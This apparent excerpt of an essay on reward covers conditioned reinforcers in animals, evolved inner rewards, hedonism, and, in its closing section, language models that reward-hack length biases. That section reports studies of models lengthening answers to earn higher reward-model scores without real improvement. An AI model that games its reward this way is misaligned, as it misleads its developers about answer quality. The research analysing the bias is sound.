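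## Clicks and tokens in animal training

Animal trainers rely on rewards that have no value to the animal at first. A dog has no use for a click, and a chimpanzee has no use for a poker chip, until a trainer pairs it with food. The animal will then work for the click or chip. Psychologists have argued since the 1930s about whether the animal comes to want the click or chip itself or still wants only the food. Their experiments come closer to an answer than any evidence available for the bicycle or the boat.

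### How a click gains its power

A trainer can teach a dog to fetch slippers in steps, a method psychologists call shaping by successive approximation. At each stage the trainer rewards only behaviour closer to the target than before. Once the dog reliably goes into the closet, the trainer rewards it only if it also approaches the slippers, so it gains little by walking in and out. By contrast, the corridor bonuses and the first bicycle reward stayed available, so an agent could keep earning them by moving in a loop.

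Food is a primary reinforcer, meaning it rewards a hungry animal's behaviour without any training. But it takes time to deliver, and a dog that gets its biscuit two seconds after picking up a slipper may have dropped the slipper by then. A click can mark the exact moment. It is a conditioned reinforcer, a stimulus that comes to reward behaviour because a trainer has paired it with food or another primary reinforcer. *What's in a Click?*, a review of research on applied animal training, describes how the trainer clicks, whistles or says a word and immediately follows it with a reward that already works. In an early demonstration by B. F. Skinner, a clicking sound that he had paired with food reinforced lever pressing when no food came, according to *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*.

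A simple learning rule captures the process. Let V be the value of the click to the animal, r the worth of whatever follows it, and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. After each click, the value changes like this:

V ← V + α(r − V)

With α = 0.2 and food worth 1, the click's value rises from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49, and reaches about 0.89 after ten pairings. If the trainer then keeps clicking without food, r is 0 and the click loses a fifth of its value each time, falling to about 0.1 after ten clicks. Psychologists call this decline extinction, and it is the usual reason for thinking that the click has value only because it has been paired with food.

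Extinction is weaker evidence for that than it looks. Under this rule the animal stores a value for the click and never thinks about food at all. An animal might instead store only the expectation of food and work out the rest when it hears the click:

value of the click = probability that food follows × what the food is worth now

Extinction reduces this value too, because the probability falls. The two accounts predict different behavior if the animal learns, while no clicks are sounding, that the food makes it ill. An animal that works out the value should lose interest in the click at once, while one with a stored value should still find the click worth 0.89 until it has heard more clicks followed by that food.

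### Chimpanzees on wages

At Yale in the 1930s, John Wolfe taught six young chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that gave one grape per chip. Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account of the work, reports that the animals cared little for the chips until they learned to spend them. Wolfe then threw down white chips mixed with brass slugs, which fitted the slot but gave no grapes. The chimpanzees grabbed both at first, but within a few days even the slowest could tell them apart. Three females who shared a cage stole white chips from one another and left the slugs on the floor.

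The chimpanzees also worked for chips, lifting a weighted handle to get either a grape or a chip they could spend later. Wolfe's 1936 report compared the performance of four animals. Three worked about as well for chips as for food, and the fourth worked better for food. When the machine dispensed slugs, they did no work. John Cowles showed in 1937 that chips could also support new learning. Two chimpanzees quickly learned a discrimination task with chips as the immediate reward, though one did better overall with food.

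So the chips rewarded behaviour, and the slugs show that the chimpanzees did not simply enjoy collecting discs. Whether they had come to like white chips for their own sake is less clear. A six-year-old male called Moos once earned 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting the eighteen-pound handle. When he started with no chips, he almost always made at least 100 lifts, but when Wolfe gave him 30 beforehand, he made 13. He seems to have earned chips in order to spend them and slowed down once he had enough, but an animal can also have enough of something it likes for its own sake, such as grapes.

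In an experiment by Wolfe, described by DeFulio and colleagues (2014), three chimpanzees chose between yellow chips, which bought water, and black chips, which bought peanuts. They had gone 16 hours without either water or food, and Wolfe switched which one they were deprived of every two days. All three generally chose the chips that bought what they currently needed. Their preference must therefore have depended on what the chips bought, but it need not have involved reasoning about water. Over many switches, they could have learned separately that yellow chips were rewarding when they were thirsty and black chips when they were hungry. To test this, one would look at their choices just after the first switch, before they could have learned both patterns.

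Some writers took the chimpanzees' use of chips as evidence of symbolic thought. Skinner disagreed. In a passage from *Cumulative Record* reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he recalls conditioning a rat to behave similarly to show that the behavior required no higher mental processes. His experiment is a fair answer to the claim about symbols, but it doesn't show how much the chimpanzees valued the chips.

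Trader, a capuchin from the San Diego zoo, learned to exchange chips of different colours for different foods with a psychologist. Natural History reports that he sometimes traded even when he had nothing to gain, handing over green chips for bread he would not eat and yellow chips for nothing. He usually did this after eating a lot of his favourite food. The magazine jokes that he wanted to make a deal for its own sake. That may be true, but he had made the same gesture hundreds of times with chips that got him food he wanted, and the habit could easily have spread to the green and yellow ones.

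### Coins that became food

Keller and Marian Breland ran a business in Arkansas that trained animals for exhibitions and television commercials. By 1961 they had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes what happened when they tried to teach some of these animals to handle money.

The Brelands tried to train a tame raccoon to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box. They first rewarded him for picking up one coin, which he learned easily. When they added the box, he rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When they required two coins for each reward, he spent seconds or minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing brought no reward but got worse over time, and the Brelands gave up the planned display.

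Their pigs did well at first. A pig would carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for one reward, and run back eagerly for the next. But over weeks or months, pig after pig slowed down because it kept dropping the coin on the way, rooting at it and tossing it in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not get enough to eat in a day.

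The raccoon and the pigs each treated the coins as their species treats food. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, which may take the shell off a crayfish, and pigs root in the ground. The raccoon could seem to have come to value coins more than food, but that would not explain why the pigs kept dropping theirs. The Brelands also trained chickens to peck toy capsules off a slide. About 20% of the birds started dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor, as they would to break a seed pod or kill an insect. The Brelands call it "instinctive drift" when learned behaviour gives way to instinctive behaviour over time.

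The effect of hunger supports the Brelands' view that the rooting was feeding behaviour. They found that the rooting grew stronger when the animal was hungrier. An animal that saw the coin purely as a means to food should instead have hurried, and hunger should have made little difference if the coin had acquired a value unconnected with food.

Pairing with food probably still played a part, since it would explain why the pigs began rooting at the coins only after weeks of earning food with them. In another exhibit, chickens pulled a loop to swing a toy bat and got food if the ball reached the back fence. The chickens had never had access to the ball, but when the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, the birds chased it all over the field and pecked it. The ball's movement had often come before food, but it also moved somewhat like prey, and the trouble with the capsules almost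 always began only when they rolled. The Brelands were training animals for shows, without control groups, so we cannot separate the two influences in their cases.

Colleagues in Skinner's tradition took the paper badly. Marian Breland Bailey recalls in an interview, CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, that they thought she and her husband were abandoning the field, and that Skinner at first thought so too.

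### Pecking that costs the bird its food

Experiments with pigeons showed the same problem under controlled conditions. If a small disc on the wall, called a key, lights up for several seconds before each delivery of grain, pigeons soon start to peck it, although pecking does nothing. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams changed the procedure so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain for that trial. A bird had only to wait to be fed, but the pigeons kept pecking. Psychologists call this negative automaintenance.

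Under this rule, the light and food remain paired as long as the bird sometimes does not peck. A pigeon that pecks on 40 of 100 trials gets grain on the other 60, so the light is still a good sign of food. If it pecked every time, light and grain would never occur together, and the pecking should fade until grain began to arrive again.

Failing to notice that pecking lost them the food does not fully explain why the birds kept pecking. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave each pigeon two kinds of trial. A peck cancelled the grain when the key was red but made no difference when it was white, and grain came on white trials as often as the bird had obtained it on red ones. The pigeons proved sensitive to the rule, but they still pecked.

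The form of the pecks suggests that the pigeons pecked the lit key as part of feeding, not because they had come to value it enough to give up a meal. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972), Schwartz and Williams distinguished short pecks from long ones. Rewarding some pecks and not others changed how often the birds made long pecks, but had no such effect on short ones, and a pigeon's first pecks at a key were short whatever the procedure. They proposed that short pecks belong to the normal feeding pattern and that food strengthens them directly, even when the pecks don't earn the bird anything. Jenkins and Moore reported in 1973 that pigeons peck a key that signals grain as if eating and a key that signals water as if drinking. A learned attraction to lit keys would not explain this difference.

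Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) offered one account that covers both the pigeons and the Brelands' animals. They compared learning to natural selection. Some principles determine which behaviours an animal produces in a situation before any reward, and reinforcement then eliminates some of those behaviours. On this view, when a trainer rewards a pig with food for carrying coins, the coming food already prompts the pig to root, and the reward for carrying has to compete with that tendency.

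### Rats at the lever and rats at the tray

Instinct explains the form of these actions better than it explains why only some animals perform them. In one procedure, a lever appears in a rat's cage for eight seconds, and then food arrives in a tray whatever the rat does. Some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and handle it until the food comes. Others, called goal-trackers, go straight to the tray and wait.

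Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, studied two lines of rats, one bred over 20 generations to be very active in an unfamiliar place and the other to be inactive. The active line became sign-trackers and the inactive line became goal-trackers. Both lines learned equally fast, so the lever evidently predicted food equally well for both.

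The researchers then stopped the food and let the rats poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly. Rats of both lines poked this hole more than they poked a hole that did nothing, and more than control rats did. For the control rats, the lever and food had come at unrelated times. So the lever had become a conditioned reinforcer for both lines, but a stronger one for the sign-trackers. Nose-poking was a new action, so the rats were not just repeating an old habit.

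Flagel and colleagues also measured dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. A popular theory holds that dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal receives and the one it expected, much like the error δ that corrected the bicycle agent's estimates. If so, as a rat learns that the lever predicts food, the burst of dopamine should shrink at the food and grow at the lever. This happened over six sessions in five rats from the sign-tracking line. In five goal-trackers, the burst at the food stayed as large as before, and the burst at the lever grew no more than in controls. Eleven ordinary rats, six of which became sign-trackers, showed the same difference, so the result was not limited to the bred lines.

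The team gave rats a dopamine-receptor blocker during seven training sessions to test whether the learning needed dopamine. Both lines responded less under the drug. In an eighth session without it, the goal-trackers went to the tray as reliably as rats that had never had the drug, but the sign-trackers still did not approach the lever. The drug had kept the sign-trackers from learning to approach it, while the goal-trackers had learned despite the drug.

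Later work mostly agrees. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, reports that switching off dopamine neurons when the cue appears also prevents rats from learning to sign-track, but not from learning to goal-track. In *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach*, a 2025 study, rats with more sensitive D2 dopamine receptors sign-tracked more. An animal can thus know that a cue predicts food without finding the cue attractive, and the attraction seems to depend on a different brain process.

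Whether an animal pursues the cue or the reward also depends on the kind of cue. In *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, Roughley and Killcross (2019) used a lever for some rats and a click for others, because a lever leads rats to sign-track and a click leads them to goal-track. This may be one practical advantage of clicker training, since a click can reward a dog without giving it an object to carry off and chew.

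### Spoiling the food

In all these experiments the animals still wanted the food, so a rat that poked its nose to get the lever might have been seeking a meal. To find out whether a cue has value of its own, experimenters make the food unattractive and then test whether the cue is still rewarding.

Holland and Rescorla (1975), in *The effect of two ways of devaluing the unconditioned stimulus*, trained rats with a cue that came before food and an earlier cue that came only before the food cue. They then either fed the rats until they were full or made the food unpleasant by spinning the rats rapidly after they ate. Both treatments reduced the rats' excitement at the food cue, as expected if that cue made them think of food. The earlier cue kept most of its effect, which had come from food through the food cue but no longer depended on the food's value.

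However, the early cue might have triggered restless movement directly, without becoming rewarding to the rats. Parkinson and colleagues addressed this in 2005. They paired a cue with food, made the food unattractive by pairing it with illness, and then gave the rats a new action that produced only the cue. The rats still learned the action. Because the action was new and the rats no longer valued the food, neither an old habit nor hope of that food can explain the result. This is the best evidence here that a cue can have value of its own.

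Sign-tracking appears to work in a similar way. In the 2015 paper *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, making the food less appealing made rats less inclined to go to the tray but no less inclined to go to the lever. Several other groups have found the same, but *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that Derman and colleagues have disputed this finding.

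Part of the disagreement may come from how experimenters make the food less valuable to the animal. According to *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, a cue's pull is the product of what the animal has learned about it and the animal's current bodily need. If the learned value is 0.9 and hunger falls from 1 to 0.1 after a large meal, the pull drops from 0.9 to 0.09, even if the animal never thinks about the food. We therefore learn little about where the lever's value comes from when a full rat ignores it. Wolfe's thirsty chimpanzees present the same problem, since thirst could have raised the pull of the yellow chips directly. Pairing the food with illness is the better method because it can put the animal off one food while leaving it hungry.

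Even then, a cue that survives the test may only have a stored value, as in the learning rule. The rats had not yet experienced the cue followed by the spoiled food. The rule predicts that if they had done so many times, the cue would have lost its value, as in ordinary extinction. The cue may also have reminded them of something good in general, and not of the food that had made them ill. So the two sets of results are compatible. Food gives the cue its value and has to keep renewing it, but between renewals the animal can want the cue regardless of whether it still wants the food. A mere means shouldn't have this independence, since a commuter whose office has moved doesn't go on wanting the train, but the cue is not a lasting final end either.

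### Motives that outlive their origins

The American personality psychologist Gordon Allport made a stronger claim in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He argued that adult motives often grow out of earlier ones and then become independent of them. For example, a man who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea years later, when he is a rich banker and no longer needs the wages. Allport thought it a mistake to look for the original need behind this longing, which now motivates the man by itself.

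In 1942 David McClelland argued that such a motive might be a case of incomplete extinction. Animals that were fed only now and then during training usually keep responding longer after the food stops than animals that were fed every time, and a sailor's rewards were surely irregular. A click loses its value when it sounds and no food follows, so leaving the clicker in a drawer does not weaken it. The banker is a poor test for this reason too, because in twenty years ashore he has had few chances to find that going to sea no longer brings the rewards it once did.

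A retired craftsman who still takes great care over every joint is a better example, because nobody pays him for the work. But another reward, such as his neighbours' admiration, may have replaced the pay, and then his motive would still depend on a reward. To establish Allport's thesis, researchers would have to follow the behaviour for a long time with every such reward removed.

Peter Bertocci raised a different problem in 1940. If repetition can turn any means into a motive, he argued, people should end up with many unrelated desires, and Allport had not explained why most habits never become desires. Flagel's results suggest part of an answer, since identical training made the lever much more desirable to one line of rats than to the other. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration* also cites research suggesting that sign-trackers are slower to give up a cue once the food stops. However,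 these findings suggest only that sign-trackers take longer to stop, whereas Allport's banker was supposed never to stop.

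## Pleasure and pain as rewards shaped by evolution

A click that an animal has learned to associate with food stops being rewarding if food no longer follows it. Food is rewarding without such pairing, and so are some less obvious things. Rats will cross an electrified grid to explore a new place, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) argues from such findings that exploring is innately rewarding. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that it leads to anything else, and the chance to explore stays rewarding without further pairing with food. The most likely explanation is that natural selection favoured ancestors that found exploring rewarding.

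### Why reproduction is a poor teacher

Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but an animal could hardly learn how to behave if producing offspring were its only reward. An animal that died before reproducing would learn nothing, and one that did reproduce would get the reward only after months or years and then have to work out which of its many earlier actions had helped.

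Pleasure and pain come much sooner. A sweet taste signals sugar, and so energy, before the body has digested any. When someone touches a hot stove, a reflex pulls the hand away before the pain arrives, but the pain leads the person to rest the hand and avoid the stove in future. People born unable to feel pain tend to accumulate burns and fractures. Sexual pleasure immediately rewards people for an act that may produce a child nine months later.

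On this view, pleasure and pain act as shaping rewards. *Learning and evolution* makes the same point about simulated creatures. It notes that what an individual senses during its life shows only very indirectly how well it is doing, and suggests that evolution may turn some of those sensations into reinforcement signals.

Such signals only predict reproductive success, so the two can come apart. Saccharin is sweet but supplies almost no energy. Contraception lets people have sex without conceiving. (It need not reduce the number of surviving descendants, since parents may raise a smaller family more successfully, but a couple who use it to remain childless leave none.)

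### Searching for the best inner reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a search problem. A fitness function F gives a score, F(h), to an agent's whole life history h. The agent never sees this score. It learns only from an inner reward function r, which gives it a number at each step. To judge a candidate r, the experimenter lets agents with that reward live in many environments, drawn at random from some range, and averages their fitness. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average:

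r* = the r that maximises E[ F(h) ]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from r, and E averages over environments and chance events. One candidate rewards whatever raises fitness. The optimal function does at least as well as this candidate, so the interesting question is whether any other does better.

In the first experiment, fitness was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. The agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved its hunger for one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and thirst returned with a probability of 10% at each step. Booth and colleagues later gave their experts a very similar task, and one expert wrote a reward that would keep the agent drinking forever.

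Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and much larger rewards for having just eaten. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way, and the most successful penalty was 0.04. Some functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agent ate too rarely, which is the same mistake the expert made. A search can discard such functions because it tests each one over whole lifetimes.

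Their second experiment put food in two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. When the agent was hungry, the best of about 54,000 reward functions gave −0.01 if it had just opened a box and −0.05 at most other steps, so opening a box was worth roughly a tenth as much as a meal. The agent learned to find and open the boxes while they were empty, so it was ready when the food came. An agent with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that boxes held food.

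During those first 10,000 steps, the agent behaved just as it would in a world where the boxes never held food. There it would have kept opening them, with a fitness of zero. Such empty boxes are the simulation's equivalent of a sweetener, because the inner reward suits the environments in which the search tested it and the agent cannot tell when it has left them.

### Why a limited agent needs a different goal

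The largest gain came in an even smaller world, a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent could not see a worm until reaching it, and it planned as if its current view showed everything, so it did not keep track of which corridors it had just searched.

With a reward for eating alone, Singh and colleagues found that the agent ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. It kept expecting food where it had eaten before. An agent that moved at random ate 60.5. The best inner reward raised the average to 408.7:

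r = 0.147 × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

The number c counts the steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action in the same state after two steps earns about 0.49, and repeating it after 100 steps earns about 0.98, while a meal adds only 0.147. So the agent that ate most got most of its reward from doing things it had not done for a while. Unlike most curiosity bonuses, this reward never fades, which suits a world where the food keeps moving.

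*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) examined when such a mismatch between the agent's goal and the designer's is useful. The researchers made the worm visible and varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. An agent that did not plan acted at random, whatever its reward. An agent that could plan eight steps ahead could reach the worm from anywhere, and no inner reward improved on the plain reward for eating. For agents between these extremes, the right inner reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning.

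Another of their worlds had a dark room covering two squares that the agent could not tell apart. An agent rewarded only for eating worms kept walking in and out of the same side of the room, expecting to emerge on the other, and ate about 14 worms per 1,000 steps. The best inner reward penalised being in places where the agent's predictions were often wrong. With this penalty, the agent went around the room and ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps, almost as many as the best possible agent that avoided the room. The same penalty would have handicapped an agent that could find its way in the dark.

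Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from an inner reward that differs from its designer's goal. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, argue similarly that a creature with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by wanting descendants directly. Human understanding is imperfect, and it was much worse for most of our evolutionary past. People now understand reproduction well enough to control it, but this knowledge has not made them want as many descendants as possible. The framework gives no reason to expect it would, because learning more about the world does not change the inner reward.

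These inner rewards work like goals in their own right and are not potential-based. A potential works more like a belief about what leads to the goal. As Singh and colleagues point out, a potential's influence fades as the agent learns, so the effect of a potential-based reward for opening boxes might have faded before the food arrived. Such a reward also could not have helped the agent that kept expecting worms in the wrong place, because it would have left that agent's best plan unchanged. It could help an agent whose only problem is planning too few steps ahead, because a potential equal to the true value of each state would let that agent choose correctly by looking one step ahead.

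These results come from tiny worlds in which the researchers chose what a reward could depend on. They included the time since the last visit because they expected it to help. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) used a different search method, evolving small programs, and also found rewards that led to better learning than the natural task reward.

### Goals that gave way to habits

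David Ackley and Michael Littman had already simulated evolution and learning together in 1991, without any outside measure of fitness. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe the design in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. Agents wandered over a grid with food, predators and hiding places, and reproduced once they had stored enough energy. Each agent had two small neural networks. An evaluation network, inherited and fixed for life, rated how good the agent's situation was. An action network chose the agent's moves and learned to favor those that raised the rating.

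This reinforcement is a change in a score given to each situation, much like potential-based shaping, but with no separate task reward. If an agent inherited a high score for being near predators, nothing it experienced could correct that score, and only the deaths of such agents could remove it from the population.

Populations that both learned and evolved survived longest. Those that only learned came close, while those that only evolved died out much sooner. Ackley and Littman also tracked the genes involved in approaching food. In early generations, the genes that rated nearness to food as good stayed much the same across the population, while the genes for the initial action network varied. Later the pattern reversed. Once agents were born approaching food, they no longer needed the inherited goal their ancestors had used to learn to do so, and the genes for that goal could drift. This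 is a version of the Baldwin effect, in which behavior that earlier generations had to learn eventually becomes innate through evolution.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* because the original report omitted the learning rates and gave no statistical tests. Across 4,000 trials of each kind, populations lasted an average of 1,075 steps if they both learned and evolved, 1,015 if they only learned, 837 if they only evolved, and 864 if they moved at random. Adding evolution to learning thus improved survival only a little. But the trials stopped at 2,000 steps, when 12% of the populations that did both were still alive, and good inherited goals may need longer to evolve.

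### Do people want pleasure itself?

Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1780 that nature had placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". Psychological hedonism is the view that pleasure and the avoidance of pain are all that anyone ultimately wants. If this is true, people want food, children and company only as means to pleasure or to avoiding pain, so they are pursuing their own reward signal.

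The use of sweeteners and contraception doesn't show whether people want pleasure itself or the things that give it. Someone who chooses a diet drink evidently isn't after the energy in sugar, but could want either the sweet taste or the pleasure of tasting it, since the drink provides both. Contraception likewise separates sex from conception, but doesn't separate the pleasure from the partner's company.

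Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, argued against hedonism in 1726. He thought that eating gives us pleasure because we want food, so the desire for food must come first. But a person might still want food only as a means to that pleasure, even though the pleasure depends on wanting food. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson reject Butler's argument for this reason in their 1998 book *Unto Others*, although they too think that people ultimately want things other than pleasure.

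Sober and Wilson's own argument, which Garson (2016) summarises in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, starts from parental care. Natural selection could have produced caring parents by making a child's welfare something they ultimately want. Or it could have made parents ultimately want only their own pleasure, and made caring pleasant. Sober and Wilson think that both designs were equally available to evolution and needed about the same energy, but that the hedonistic one is less reliable. A hedonistic parent helps only if the child's danger causes the parent distress, or if the parent expects helping to bring pleasure or relief. For example, if parents notice 90% of dangers, and the necessary feeling or expectation follows 95% of the time, a parent who ultimately wants the child to be safe acts in 90% of cases and a hedonistic parent acts in 85.5%.

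Critics reply that the extra step could be reliable. Selection might have given parents an inborn belief that helping their children feels good, and protected that belief from contrary evidence. In my made-up figures, raising 95% to 100% removes the difference. The argument is also about which design was more likely to evolve, so it can't replace evidence about people's actual motives.

A commentary on the book, also called *Unto Others* (2000), argues that such evidence already exists. Psychologists have tested, for instance by offering an easy way to leave, whether people who feel empathy for someone in need are trying to help that person or to relieve their own discomfort. According to the commentary, the experiments favour genuine concern for the other person, and the selfish explanations that Sober and Wilson still allow have already failed. But a hedonist can keep proposing subtler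 inner rewards, such as the satisfaction of having done right, and each needs a new experiment to test it.

Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give its user any experiences they liked, including those of raising a happy child, while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to use it. If they really would, they seem to want an actual child as well as the pleasure. A hedonist can answer that they refuse because the thought of the tank is unpleasant now, so people's responses depend on what they imagine when they hear the story.

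Garson proposes that hedonism conflates two claims. The first is that people ultimately want only pleasure, and the second is that an ultimate desire lasts only if it is associated with pleasure. The second can be true without the first. A mother may want her child to be well for the child's own sake, even if that desire would fade without any link to pleasure. As with the green cell in the corridor, she pursues the rewarded feature, here her child's well-being, and the reward signal, pleasure, explains why she keeps pursuing it.

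This fits the case of some Parkinson's patients who compulsively want more of their medication, L-DOPA, although they do not greatly enjoy it. Garson cautions that nobody seems to have documented a person who strongly wants something but expects no pleasure from it. His own view is also hard to refute, because he allows that the pleasure of merely imagining a desire's fulfilment can sustain the desire. Evidence that dopamine strengthens desires directly, and that pleasure is only a side effect, would count against his view.

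### Dispositions with no single end

Hedonists and most of their opponents think that people desire some things for their own sake and other things as a means to them. A third view is that evolution left people with a collection of dispositions that need not serve any common end. On this view, people reach for sweet things, recoil from rot and comfort crying babies because ancestors who did so left more descendants. Such a collection is closest to a reinforced policy, although natural selection rather than learning may have produced some of the dispositions.

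Ackley and Littman's agents lend this view some support, since selection stopped preserving the goal of being near food once an inherited habit produced the same behaviour. But dispositions alone explain too little about people. A couple who go through years of fertility treatment are following a plan that was unavailable to their ancestors, and much of it is unpleasant. They seem to want a child as an end, and to recognise a new means to it. A hedonist could say that they expect the child to make them happy. Either way, they aren't just acting out an old habit. The view is more convincing as a claim that people have several ends and many habits, with no single end behind them all.

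### Is selection anything like a designer?

Natural selection is not an agent and never had a goal, so people who use contraception have not betrayed one, much as the boat never abandoned its race. Some genes became more common because of their effects, and nobody intended them to. Sorg and colleagues describe evolution as playing "the role of agent-designer", which is harmless as long as the role is only that of a filter. The framework requires a way to rank reward functions, and differences in reproduction provide one without anyone intending it. The comparison with shaping still holds in that the effects for which selection preserved a pleasure can differ from what people seek when they pursue it.

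A more technical objection is that selection acts on genes over generations, while rewards act within a single life. Pleasure and pain are part of a person's reward from the start, as the game score was for the boat. They aren't a bonus that evolution adds to an existing reward for fitness. The optimal reward framework accounts for this with two nested searches. Over generations, selection finds rewards that work across many environments, such as a liking for opening boxes. Within its life, each agent learns where the boxes are. Evolution is therefore more like a designer revising a reward after watching many agents than like the training of a single agent.

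Culture is harder to explain through rewards shaped by evolution. People learn to enjoy the burn of chilli and the bitterness of coffee, sensations that normally warn animals off. Ideas about how many children to have can change within a generation, much faster than genes could. One reply is that culture works through inborn rewards, such as other people's approval, and changes only what earns them. Singh and colleagues' experiments do not test this reply, because their agents had no one to learn from. It is plausible for a monk who keeps a vow of celibacy in a community that admires him, but a long enough list of inborn rewards could explain any way of life after the fact. A hermit who keeps the same vow for decades with nobody watching would be a better test than the monk, if the inborn reward supposed to sustain the vow were specified beforehand.

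## Length, format and style rewards in language models

Developers of language models can state what they want but can measure only part of it. A program can check whether the answer to a sum is right, but it cannot easily check whether an explanation is clear or its tone suits the reader. Developers therefore add rewards for features that tend to go with good answers, or train a second model to predict what people will like. Training in these ways has made one model prone to mentioning goblins and others long-winded or flattering.

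### Two ways to score an answer

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. Yang and colleagues describe the state as the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action as the next token. Before reinforcement learning starts, the model has learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers.

Some rewards come from a fixed rule, such as 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 if it does not. Others come from a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score R. Developers train it on pairs of answers from which people, or another language model, have picked the better one. It learns scores that fit these choices according to the formula

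P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. They can also add terms to either kind of reward, such as terms for length, format, language or tone.

A bonus for length can also get in without anyone adding it. Suppose people prefer a right answer to a wrong one of the same length 73% of the time. The reward model fits this with a difference of 1 between their scores. Suppose people also prefer the longer of two right answers 60% of the time when it has 80 extra words. That corresponds to a difference of about 0.4, or 0.005 per word. If the reward model applies the same rate to answers of any length, it produces these scores:

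| Answer | Words | For being right | For length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 60 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Long and wrong | 300 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Long and right | 300 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.50 |

A wrong answer of 300 words scores higher than a correct one of 60, because the extra length adds 1.2 to the reward and correctness adds only 1. A long, correct answer still scores highest, but lengthening the answer raises the reward on every question, including those the model cannot solve.

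A language model only adds to its text, so it cannot return to an earlier state, and there is no positive reward cycle in the strict sense. The bonus still rewards the model for continuing, just as part of the corridor bonus rewarded the agent for every step before it arrived. Language models are usually trained without discounting, in which case the bonus has the form of potential-based shaping, with a potential of 0.005 times the number of words so far. Like DIVER's diversity bonus, it can still change which answer is best, because the finished text keeps its potential.

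### How much of the gain was length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much training with reward models depended on length. It used three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to open questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and conversations in which a language model had written both the better and the worse reply. After training, the average answer to the open questions grew from 100 tokens to 230.

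To isolate the effect of length, they grouped answers of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. If the model had learned to write better answers of a given length, its reward should have risen within the groups. Increases within groups accounted for only 2% of the total gain in reward on the open questions, 27% on the conversations, and 53% on the technical answers, which started close to the length limit and so had less room to grow.

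They then replaced the reward model with a rule that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|

An answer at the target length earns 1, and one half as long earns 0.5, regardless of its content. Language models acting as judges preferred answers from the model trained with this length reward to the original model's answers 56% of the time on the open questions, compared with 58% after training with the real reward model. On the conversations, the figures were 64% with the length reward and 63% with the real reward model.

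The judges may have preferred longer answers, but that cannot be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time on the open questions, even though it was longer than the answers from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model ruled out empty repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully. Some of the added length may therefore have been useful, but the reward model contributed little that a word count could not.

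Newer models show the same tendency. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to write summaries. Its average summary grew from 142 tokens to 341, while its score for overlap with reference summaries rose only from 22.8 to 24.1.

### A length bias outside the reward

Training on checkable answers avoids the reward model's bias toward length, since a wrong answer earns 0 however long it is. Yet models trained this way also wrote longer and longer answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced part of this growth to the formula that turns rewards into updates, though many researchers had taken it as a sign of deeper reasoning.

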